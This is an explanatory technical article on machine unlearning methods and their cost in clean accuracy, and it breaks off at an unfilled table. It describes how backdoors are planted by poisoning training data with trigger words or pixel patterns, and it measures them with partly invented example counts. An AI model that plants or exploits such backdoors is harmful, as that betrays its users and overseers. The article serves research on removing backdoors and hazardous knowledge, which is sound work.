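# Machine unlearning for removing unwanted behaviours and backdoors, and its cost in clean accuracy

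## What does it mean to make a trained model unlearn a behaviour?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove a certain behaviour, or the influence of certain data, without full retraining. A user may ask a company to erase her records, a publisher may find its books in a training set, or an engineer may discover that somebody has tampered with the data and that the model now misbehaves when given a particular trigger. Most methods train the model a little more on examples of what should be removed. Because a neural network stores what it has learned across shared weights, this extra training rarely affects only its target and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs too.

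### Losses, gradient steps and two ways to compare predictions

A news classifier might sort articles into four classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. For each article, it outputs four probabilities that add up to one. Its weights, the millions of adjustable numbers inside the network, determine those probabilities.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits the right answer. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. Suppose a model gives an article about interest rates an 85% probability of being Business, the correct class. The loss is −ln 0.85, or about 0.16. If the model had given Business only 5%, the loss would be −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Language models that write text train on the same loss, with the next word (strictly, the next token) as the correct class.

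The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved. A gradient step moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, a small constant that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step over many small batches of examples. Reversing the sign of the step raises the loss instead. This is called gradient ascent, and it is the simplest way to make a model unlearn an example.

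Cross-entropy needs a correct label. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence needs only two predictions, p and q, and measures how far apart they are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two predictions agree exactly. Suppose that inserting one odd word into the interest-rate article changes the prediction to 94% Sports and 2% for each other category. The divergence is about 3.1 from the old prediction to the new one and about 2.6 from the new to the old, so the order matters. KL divergence doesn't use labels, so it suits questions such as whether a model still behaves as it did last week.

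### From deleting data to removing a behaviour

Cao and Yang (2015) introduced the term "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They wanted systems that could forget a piece of training data and everything derived from it. Their motives included privacy and security, since a malware detector has to forget any bad samples that an attacker slips into its training data. Their method worked for algorithms that depend on the training data only through a few sums. To forget a sample, the system subtracts it from each sum and recomputes the model. Retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, without one polluted sample took more than a day, while the subtraction took less than a second.

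Deep networks have no such sums from which to subtract one article's contribution, because every gradient step depends on all the steps before it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) limits each example's influence in advance by splitting the training data into separate shards, training one model on each, and combining their predictions by vote. To delete an example, only the model whose shard held it has to be retrained. On two simple tasks, this was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as full retraining and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points, though starting from an already trained network recovered much of that loss.

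Bourtoule and colleagues define exact unlearning as follows: training on a data point and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution of models as never training on it. The definition compares distributions because two training runs on identical data end with different weights, since the starting values and the order of batches are random.

Approximate unlearning requires the unlearned model to come within some tolerance of the retrained one, under a stated measure of distance. In *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, a survey that has not been peer reviewed, Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare the two models' outputs on the deleted examples and give KL divergence as one possible measure. This is fairly easy to compute, but two models can agree on the deleted examples and differ everywhere else. A distance between whole distributions of models is a far stricter test,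 but hardly anyone has the resources to run it on a large network. Tu and colleagues regard exact unlearning as impractical for large language models, which leaves approximate methods.

Removing a behaviour is different from removing a list of data, which has been the target so far. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a dataset of shapes from which someone wants to remove one star and two circles. A model retrained without those three still recognises the two circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star, because stars were scarce. This is a complete success as data deletion. If the aim was to make the model lose circles and stars altogether, it falls short because the model still recognises circles.

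In their terms, "untraining" removes the effect of the listed examples, and "unlearning" removes the whole pattern that the examples represent. The two can call for opposite actions. If the model never memorised the listed examples in particular, untraining them should leave the model almost unchanged, while unlearning the pattern would still take a large change.

The two goals also differ in how they can be checked. Deletion can be checked against a model retrained without the listed data, a test that takes a lot of compute but is well defined. The matching test for a behaviour is a model that never saw any instance of it, and building one requires the full list of instances. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that such a list often can't be obtained, and that some abilities, such as detecting edges in images, arise from so many examples that no natural list exists. False statements that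 a language model makes up are also difficult because, as Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, they have no particular training example behind them to remove.

Full retraining is the gold standard for deletion, but it can be a poor standard for removing a behaviour when developers have found only some of the data that causes it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tampered with about 1% of the training data of image classifiers. In one test, they turned a few pixels white in the bottom right corner of some pictures and relabelled those pictures as class zero, so the models learned to answer "class zero" whenever the white pixels appeared. They then retrained from scratch without the tampered pictures that a developer might have found. Even when 80% of the tampered pictures were removed, the models still learned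 the behaviour from the rest. Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method that edits weights directly, removed the behaviour with only 10% of the tampered pictures identified. However, it noticeably lowered overall accuracy and failed completely on a second kind of tampering, in which the attacker swapped labels between two classes.

Researchers disagree about what "machine unlearning" should mean. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for deleting a precisely specified dataset, with the retrained model as the benchmark. Triantafillou and colleagues call that untraining and would reserve "unlearning" for removing a behaviour. Yoon and colleagues have a good argument about evidence. Many papers claim that a model has forgotten something when it has only stopped giving the expected answer to a fixed set of questions, and rephrasing the question or training the model a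 little further often brings the answer back. One objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model to check. Yoon and colleagues reply that researchers should then use a stated substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or a checkpoint from before the bad data was introduced, or else drop the claim that the data's influence is gone.

In practice, however, people use the word broadly, to cover both data and behaviours, and work on backdoors needs this broad sense. The dispute also matters less for backdoors than elsewhere. In an experiment, the researcher who planted the bad examples has a complete list of them, and Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the two definitions coincide when the list is complete. The researcher can also retrain a clean model for comparison. Researchers rarely have either advantage with other unwanted behaviours.

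### The working parts, and two neighbours of unlearning

Nearly every method needs a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose. In data deletion, these are the training records to be deleted. In behaviour removal, they are demonstrations of the behaviour, which need not come from the original training data. The retain set contains examples on which the model should behave as before. In the deletion literature, it means all the remaining training data, but for a large language model it is in practice a modest sample of ordinary text.

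Many methods also use a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, as a baseline for comparison during training. Papers use the term differently, however. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) uses it for the original model, whereas Yoon and colleagues use it for the model retrained without the forget set. "Retrained model" is a safer name for the latter, which is usually the ideal but seldom available.

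*LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning in language models, sets four criteria for successfully unlearning a behaviour. Outputs on the forget set should move well away from the unwanted ones. This change should extend to paraphrases outside the forget set, which is the criterion that distinguishes removing a behaviour from deleting records. Outputs on the retain set should stay close to what they were, and unlearning should take less compute than retraining.

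Refusal training can look like unlearning. It teaches a language model to answer certain requests with "I don't know" or a polite no, but the withheld knowledge may remain in the weights. Yoon and colleagues show how this distorts scores on a benchmark. A blanket refusal pushes the overlap with the correct answer towards zero, which counts as perfect forgetting, even though a model that had never seen the data might still get some of the answers partly right. Filters on a model's inputs or outputs change even less, because they leave the weights alone. For example, a wrapper that deletes a dangerous word before the article reaches the classifier protects only people who run the model through the wrapper.

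A developer who filters out every bad example before training ends up with exactly the comparison model that Triantafillou and colleagues describe, and has nothing to unlearn. Unlearning is for developers who discover the bad examples only after training.

### Backdoors, and how to measure one

A backdoor is a hidden association that makes a model behave in a chosen way when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style or an image pattern, such as the white pixels used by Goel and colleagues. An attacker usually plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means inserting the trigger into some examples and changing their labels to a class they choose. The model learns its normal task from the clean examples and the backdoor from the poisoned ones.

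Suppose an attacker has done this to the news classifier, so that it answers "Sports" whenever the text contains a particular rare word. We can describe its condition with three measures.

- Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger.
- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour. Here it makes sense to count only articles that are not about sport, since "Sports" is the right answer for the rest.
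- Triggered accuracy is accuracy against the true labels when the trigger is in every test input.

The following counts are invented. The test set has 1,000 articles, 250 from each class. Without the rare word, the backdoored classifier labels 910 correctly, a clean accuracy of 91.0%. With the word in every article, it labels 735 of the 750 non-sport articles "Sports", an ASR of 98.0%. It correctly labels 12 of the other 15 non-sport articles and 248 of the 250 sports articles, whose correct label happens to be the backdoor's target, so triggered accuracy is 260/1,000, or 26.0%. The table compares this classifier with five others that an attempt at unlearning might produce.

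| Classifier (all counts invented) | Clean accuracy | ASR | Triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, before unlearning | 910/1,000 = 91.0% | 735/750 = 98.0% | 260/1,000 = 26.0% |
| Trigger now produces "Business" | 905/1,000 = 90.5% | 6/750 = 0.8% | 270/1,000 = 27.0% |
| Answers "World" to everything | 250/1,000 = 25.0% | 0/750 = 0.0% | 250/1,000 = 25.0% |
| Backdoor partly removed | 910/1,000 = 91.0% | 225/750 = 30.0% | 700/1,000 = 70.0% |
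| Backdoor gone, classifier damaged | 700/1,000 = 70.0% | 60/750 = 8.0% | 700/1,000 = 70.0% |
| Repaired | 900/1,000 = 90.0% | 15/750 = 2.0% | 895/1,000 = 89.5% |

The backdoored classifier would rank above the repaired one on clean accuracy alone. A backdoor is designed not to affect ordinary inputs, so high clean accuracy is no evidence of safety. On ASR alone, the classifier that answers "World" to everything scores best, though it is useless. ASR alone also fails to detect trigger shifting, as in the second row, where the rare word still controls the answer but now produces a different one. Triggered accuracy exposes both problems, but it is 70.0% for both the partly removed backdoor and the damaged classifier. Only comparing it with clean accuracy shows whether the trigger or general damage caused the errors.

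Real backdoors can be as stark as the invented one. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) used rare words as the trigger and poisoned 10% of the training articles outside the target class in AG News, a dataset with these same four classes. BERT, a small language model, then had a clean accuracy of 90.40%, a triggered accuracy of 25.10% and an ASR of 99.87%, which they call the label flip rate and count only over articles from outside the target class. If the four classes are equally large in their test set of 1,000 articles, 749 of the 750 articles outside the target class flipped, and the model correctly classified only the one that did not flip and the 250 already in the target class.

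Triggered accuracy should also be judged against what a clean model achieves, rather than against 100%. Chapagain and colleagues use a BERT retrained on clean data alone as the baseline. It scores 89.63% with the rare-word trigger, but only 78.26% with a trigger that rewrites each article into an unusual sentence structure. The retrained model has no backdoor, so the rewriting presumably lowers its score by making the articles harder to classify. An unlearned model that reaches 78% on that attack therefore performs about as well as the clean one.

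## Which training objectives make a model forget?

Suppose the developer of the backdoored news classifier has found the trigger and gathered a forget set of a few hundred articles that contain it, each with the "Sports" label that the attacker wanted. She then needs an objective, the quantity that further training will minimise. Her choice determines how training changes the model and whether the updates shrink once the model has forgotten.

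### Gradient ascent

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For an example with label y, the cross-entropy loss is L = −ln p_y. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y)$$

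Ordinary training lowers the loss −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the label, by raising the label's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y. This push shrinks to nothing as p_y approaches 1, so training settles down. Gradient ascent pushes the same logit down with the same strength, so its push grows as the model forgets. The push is only 0.01 when the model gives the unwanted label a probability of 99%, but 0.99 when that probability has fallen to 1% and there is hardly anything left to forget. It then approaches 1 and stays there, because −ln p_y has no upper limit and ascent can always raise it further.

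The derivatives for the other classes cause a separate problem. Ascent raises each of their logits in proportion to its current probability. If the classifier gives a triggered article 97% Sports, 2% Business and 0.5% each for World and Sci/Tech, the Business logit rises four times as fast as each of the other two, whether or not the article is really about business. This is one way unlearning can lead to trigger shifting.

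For a language model, x is a prompt, y is the unwanted response and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives that response. Gradient ascent then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

averaged over the forget set. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analysed this objective on a simple classifier. The gradient from an example stayed the same size after the model had forgotten it, so the weights moved away from their starting point at a steady rate throughout training. The paper then tested the objective on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A language model is first trained on all of the authors and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. TOFU measures model utility,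 which covers the remaining authors and general knowledge, and forget quality, which is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten authors. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference between the two models.

Gradient ascent soon reduced the model's utility to zero and made it write gibberish. Forget quality improved briefly and then fell, because a model that writes gibberish doesn't resemble a retrained one. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. On the 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step. Stopping early would avoid the worst damage, but the best step to stop at varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

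*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) used gradient ascent to make CLIP, an image classifier, forget eight tasks such as reading digits and recognising cars. In the smallest model, average accuracy on those tasks fell from 48.3% to 2.7%, but accuracy on ImageNet, which was supposed to be preserved, also fell, from 63.4% to 0.25%. The paper also applied gradient ascent on toxic comments to GPT-2 Large, an early language model. The model stopped producing toxic text altogether, but its perplexity on ordinary text (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose from 16.4 to more than 10 billion.

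The outcome also depends heavily on the training settings. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran gradient ascent on the 5% TOFU task with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and utility fell from 0.62 to 0.00. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) ran it on the same task with a Llama 2 model of the same size, and utility fell only to 0.56, but the model had barely forgotten anything. It scored 0.92 on a measure of how exactly it reproduced the original answers, compared with 0.67 for a retrained model. Forget quality was practically zero in both experiments.

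Shankar and colleagues conclude in their survey that gradient ascent starts a new path from the trained weights and leaves the underlying representations largely intact. They therefore reject the intuitive description of it as training run backwards.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps the direction of gradient ascent but adds a brake. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model. The forget set contains only answers to reject, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred half of the formula. Write r for the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the probability of the unwanted response now divided by its probability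 before unlearning. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where β is a positive constant. To find the gradient, note that the gradient of r^β is β r^β ∇ln π_θ(y|x), since the reference model is frozen. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[W\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y|x)\right], \qquad W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

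This is the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by W. Before the first step, the model and its reference are identical, so r = 1 and W = 1. If β = 0.1 and the log-probability of the response has fallen by 20 nats (natural-log units), then r^β = e⁻², or about 0.135, and W is about 0.24. After a fall of 50 nats, W is about 0.01, so the example has almost no further influence on training.

If the probability of each token in a 100-token response falls by 18%, the log-probability of the whole response falls by about 20 nats, which divides its probability by nearly 500 million. A classifier outputs only one label, so the fall is usually much smaller. If the probability of "Sports" drops from 98% to 1%, its log-probability falls by only 4.6 nats, and the factor W is still 0.77 with β = 0.1, compared with 0.02 with β = 1. A value of β that works for paragraphs can therefore leave NPO close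 to plain gradient ascent on a classifier.

The NPO loss can't fall below zero, whereas the gradient ascent loss can fall without limit. The NPO loss approaches zero only as the probability of the response does, so the model keeps drifting, but ever more slowly. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting weights grows with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO, and in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent. They also show that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

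On the 5% TOFU task, only variants of NPO achieved a forget quality above 0.05. When NPO was combined with a loss on the retain set, the model answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but with the wrong facts, much as a model that had never read about them might.

NPO works less well when the knowledge to be removed overlaps with what the model should keep. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge, measured with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. They also tested the model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The original model scored 64.4% on the hazardous questions and 59.8% on MMLU. Gradient ascent alone reduced both scores to 24.7%. NPO alone reduced them to 27.1% and 30.8%, so it too removed most of the knowledge that MMLU tests. On hazardous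 knowledge about cyberattacks, NPO kept the MMLU score higher, at 52.9%, but reduced the score on the hazardous questions only from 44.4% to 34.7%, while gradient ascent reduced it to 23.4%.

Fan and colleagues trace some of NPO's weaknesses to the reference model. W starts at 1 for every example, so NPO behaves like gradient ascent in the first epoch (one pass through the forget set), and they found that utility dropped most in the early epochs. NPO also compares each response with its own starting probability, which doesn't account for how strongly the model had memorised it. On the 5% TOFU task, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.81 on the half of the forget set with the longest answers but only 0.58 on the half with the shortest.

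Their alternative, SimNPO, needs no reference model. It uses q, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model now gives to the tokens of the response. Without an optional margin that Fan and colleagues usually set to zero, the loss and the factor on the ascent gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1 + q^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad W' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2q^{\beta}}{1 + q^{\beta}}$$

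where |y| is the number of tokens. Dividing by the length stops long responses from dominating the gradient merely because they have more tokens. The rest of the factor depends on how confident the model is at the moment. With β = 2, it is 0.90 when q is 0.9 and 0.02 when q is 0.1. A response that the model barely knew in the first place therefore gets little attention from the start.

Fan and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.99 for SimNPO on the 5% task, against 0.79 for NPO, with almost the same utility (0.58 and 0.57). But in a later comparison by Zhai and colleagues, SimNPO scored lower than NPO on Llama 2 (0.47 against 0.63) and the same on Llama 3.1 (0.63). SimNPO also damages general ability too much to use without a retain loss. Fan and colleagues obtained their results with one added, although *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes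 SimNPO as working without an explicit retain objective. When Xiao and colleagues left the retain loss out, MMLU accuracy fell to 27.1% on the biology task.

### Training towards a replacement

Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO lower the probability of the unwanted answer without specifying what should replace it. A developer can instead choose a replacement and train the model towards it with cross-entropy. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit for class k is then p_k − t_k, where p_k is the model's probability for that class and t_k is the replacement's. This derivative is zero when the model's prediction matches the replacement, so training has a definite endpoint.

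For the backdoored classifier, the natural replacement is the correct label. Somebody reads the triggered article, sees that it is about interest rates and labels it Business. Training pushes up the Business logit strongly at first, because its probability is close to zero, and more weakly as the classifier learns the right answer. This also addresses trigger shifting, because the objective penalises every wrong class. However, the method requires somebody to know or work out the correct label for each example.

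Private facts in a language model have no correct alternative, so researchers often train the model to give a refusal such as "I don't know" instead. These refusals easily spread to other questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way, or with DPO and a refusal as the preferred answer, gave similar replies to commonsense questions. Fan and colleagues found that training towards "I don't know" gave a forget quality of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ on the 5% TOFU task, while utility stayed at 0.57. Forget quality is a harsh test here because a retrained model would guess rather than refuse. A refusal might still satisfy a developer who only wants to keep a secret from coming out.

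Plausible false answers come closer to what a retrained model would write, but somebody has to produce them, and the model can also start giving false answers to questions it should still answer correctly. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Preference Optimization*, show an example from AltPO, a method that trains on alternative answers. The model was asked about Jaime Vasquez, an author it was supposed to remember, and gave his name as Luis Marcelo Garcia. They chose the example to promote their own method, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

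The replacement can also be a flat target, which represents complete uncertainty by giving each of the four news classes t = 0.25. If a classifier gives a triggered article 97% Sports, training applies a downward push of 0.72 to the Sports logit, and the push ends when Sports reaches 25%. A flat target needs no correct labels, but a good classifier should still recognise the topic of an article that is plainly about interest rates.

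Zhang and colleagues tested random relabelling on artificial data with two classes, replacing the forget set's labels with coin flips. It was the only method in the comparison that did not come close to the retrained model on that set, presumably because the retrained model's predictions there were still better than chance. For a language model, a flat distribution over the whole vocabulary would make "the" as likely as an obscure word fragment. Zhai and colleagues tested PDU, a method that maximises uncertainty over the full vocabulary. On Llama 2, its forget quality was 0.002 and its fluency score fell from 0.86 to 0.48. It did much better on Llama 3.1, with a forget quality of 0.52 and a fluency score of 0.81.

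### Moving internal activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a language model so that its activations at one chosen layer become useless on the forget set. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token, which later layers use to predict what comes next. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes the aim as scrambling the activations on hazardous data and leaving them unchanged on everything else.

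Let a′ be the activations of the model in training and a those of the original model. RMU minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left\|a' - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left\|a' - a\right\|^2$$

Here u is a random direction fixed before training, c sets how far along u the target lies, and α weights the retain term. The gradient of the forget term with respect to the activations a′ is 2(a′ − cu), so it shrinks as the activations approach the target cu and is zero when they reach it.

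RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark*, which also introduced the multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that Xiao and colleagues used. An early version of the paper (2024) used a direction computed from prompts instead of a random target. It took the activations for a prompt such as "You are a novice at penetration testing", subtracted those for the same sentence with "an expert", and pushed the model's activations in the direction of the difference. On Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, this method reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The forget set for biology consisted of research papers and contained none of the test questions.

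RMU can work from texts on the subject, an advantage over gradient ascent and NPO, which need the unwanted responses. However, it needs access to the network's internals and a reference model. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, RMU reduced the biology score to 28.0% and kept MMLU at 50.1%, compared with 30.8% on MMLU for NPO alone. This comparison favours RMU because it has a built-in retain term. NPO with an added retain loss reached 38.2% on MMLU.

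In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) show theoretically that steering activations towards a random target causes forgetting by lowering the model's confidence in its next tokens, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers. Activations generally grow larger in later layers, so a fixed c may no longer move them far enough. Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, scales the target with the size of the original activations. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives the target as βǁaǁu, where ǁaǁ is the length of the original activation vector and β is a scaling factor unrelated to the one in NPO.

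The choice of direction can affect behaviour unrelated to the forget set. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents truthfulness, and both models it tested became more truthful on a separate benchmark while they unlearned the hazardous knowledge. A badly chosen direction could presumably do harm in the same way. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations regardless of which features they encode, since wanted and unwanted knowledge often overlap, and proposes a more selective version. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) redirects activations to a region in which the model expresses that it can't answer, which amounts to training the model to refuse through its activations.

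### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco and colleagues make a model forget without a forgetting loss. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on the unwanted behaviour, so that it becomes worse. The task vector τ is the difference between the weights after and before this fine-tuning. Subtracting it moves the original weights the opposite way:

$$\tau = \theta_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta, \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta - s\,\tau$$

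The developer chooses the scale s, a positive number, by testing several values on held-out data. These tests are the only guide to how much to subtract. All the training is ordinary, stable gradient descent on the copy, so the subtraction itself cannot diverge.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" reduced toxicity in GPT-2 Large by fine-tuning a copy on highly toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning the original on non-toxic comments instead, a form of replacement training, reduced the share only to 1.8% and raised perplexity to 17.2.

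With the largest CLIP model, subtracting a task's vector lowered average accuracy on the tasks to forget from 64.8% to 19.0%, and accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 72.9%. With a random vector of the same size, ImageNet accuracy also fell to 72.9%, but accuracy on the tasks to forget was still 60.9%. The forgetting therefore came from the vector's direction, while its size alone could account for the loss on ImageNet. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, except when the tasks are similar, such as several that involve recognising digits. This helps explain why subtracting one task's vector does little damage to other tasks.

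*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) supports this with theory. It proves, in a simplified setting with two-class tasks, that subtraction can unlearn one task when the others are irrelevant to it or contradict it. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks that overlap with what the model must keep. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists applications to untruthful and toxic text, social bias and hallucination, which are all broad tendencies.

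Subtracting task vectors has done badly at removing specific memorised text. Fan and colleagues tested it on MUSE, a benchmark in which a model must forget particular news articles or books. The score for word-for-word recall fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 for the books, and rose from 58.3 to 77.4 for the news articles. One possible explanation is that cross-entropy gradients are close to zero when a model already predicts a text almost perfectly, so the task vector produced by further training on that text may contain little of what the model memorised.

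### Choosing tokens and reshaping whole distributions

In a response such as "She typically writes her books in English", only the word "English" reveals the information to be forgotten. Gradient ascent and NPO penalise the whole sentence, including grammar that the model uses everywhere else. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to target the penalty more precisely.

Zhai and colleagues call theirs PALU. A separate language model first marks the sensitive spans in each response. PALU then acts only on the first few tokens of each span, on the theory that once the opening of a name or date is gone, the model will not find its way to the rest. At those positions it takes the K tokens that the original model considered most likely and pulls their logits towards a common value c:

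$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{local}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top } K}\left(z_i - c\right)^2$$

The gradient for each of these logits is 2(z_i − c)/K, which is zero once they all equal c. Making these logits equal prevents the unwanted token's probability from passing to a close synonym, as it can under gradient ascent, without flattening the distribution over the entire vocabulary. A KL penalty keeps the predictions for ordinary words close to the original model's.

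On the 5% TOFU task with Llama 2, PALU had a forget quality of 0.71 and a utility of 0.62, compared with 0.63 and 0.59 for NPO. The original model's utility was 0.63. With Llama 3.1, PALU's forget quality was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for the best competitor, TPO, which also targets selected tokens. These results depend on marking the right spans, which is easy for a name in a short answer but harder for a behaviour such as flattery that runs through a whole paragraph.

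Qin and colleagues propose DiPO, which works with the full distribution over the next token. It constructs two altered versions of the model's own predictions, one with the most confident tokens suppressed and one with them amplified, and trains the model towards the first and away from the second. This provides a training target, which NPO lacks, and nobody has to write replacement answers. On the 10% TOFU task, they report a forget quality of 0.86, compared with 0.45 for the strongest competitor.

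That comparison makes the gain look larger than it is. Forget quality is a p-value, so a model that scores 0.45 has already passed the test, and a score of 0.86 doesn't mean it has forgotten twice as much. Scores also vary between laboratories. On the 5% task, NPO scored 0.79 in Fan and colleagues' experiments and 0.63 in Zhai and colleagues', a larger difference than that between NPO and PALU on Llama 2. PALU's higher utility is stronger evidence that precision helps.

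The table compares the forgetting part of each objective, without any added retain loss.

| Objective | What it moves the model towards | Is the loss bounded? | Data and other requirements | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Anything except the unwanted output | No | Unwanted outputs | Collapse into gibberish; trigger shifting |
| NPO | Anything except the unwanted output, with a fading push | Yes | Unwanted outputs; reference model | Resembles gradient ascent early on; uneven forgetting |
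| SimNPO | The same, judged by current confidence | Yes | Unwanted outputs | Loss of general knowledge |
| Refusal or correct label | A chosen answer | Yes | A suitable answer for every example | Refusals spread to harmless questions; wrong or missing labels |
| Flat distribution | Complete uncertainty | Yes | Inputs, and positions in the text | Less fluent text; ignores what the model should still know |
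| RMU | A random point in activation space | Yes | Texts on the subject; access to activations | Nonsense answers; damage to overlapping knowledge |
| Task vector | The opposite of fine-tuning on the behaviour | No forgetting loss | Enough examples to teach the behaviour; held-out data to set the scale | Leaves memorised text in place |
| PALU | Equal scores for the likeliest tokens | Yes | Marked sensitive spans; reference model | Misses anything that nobody marked |
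| DiPO | The model's own predictions with confident tokens suppressed | Yes | Unwanted outputs; reference model | May suppress confident tokens that reveal nothing |

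## How is forgetting weighed against what should be kept?

Most forget losses contain no information about ordinary articles, so minimising one on its own can ruin the classifier's normal performance. The developer therefore adds a retain loss, computed on clean articles with their correct labels, and minimises a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_f + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

Here L_f is the forget loss, L_r is the retain loss, and λ is the retain weight, a positive number the practitioner chooses. A higher λ better preserves performance on the retain set but slows forgetting. The retain loss is usually cross-entropy. Some methods instead use the KL divergence from a reference model's predictions, which also preserves that model's mistakes.

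When the forget loss is negated cross-entropy, researchers call the method gradient difference, because its gradient is λ times the cross-entropy gradient on the retain set minus the cross-entropy gradient on the forget set. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *GRU* that λ is typically set to 1 and warn that the forget term tends to dominate. Results vary a lot between models. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments on the 5% TOFU task, gradient difference left Llama 3.1 with a utility of 0.55 and a fluency score of 0.80, but Llama 2 with only 0.36 and 0.23.

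### Why one fixed weight works badly

The forget and retain losses can differ in scale before training starts. A forget loss that sums over 100 tokens has a gradient roughly 100 times as large as one that averages over them, so λ = 1 balances the two losses differently in each case. The right λ also depends on the model.

*Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (Bu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient difference on the 10% TOFU task with three fixed weights, equivalent to λ = 0.11, 1 and 9. In the table, memorisation is the overlap between the model's answers and the original answers on the forget set, and utility is the same overlap on the retain set. Both were about 1.00 before unlearning.

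| Model | λ = 0.11: memorisation / utility | λ = 1: memorisation / utility | λ = 9: memorisation / utility |
|---|---|---|---|
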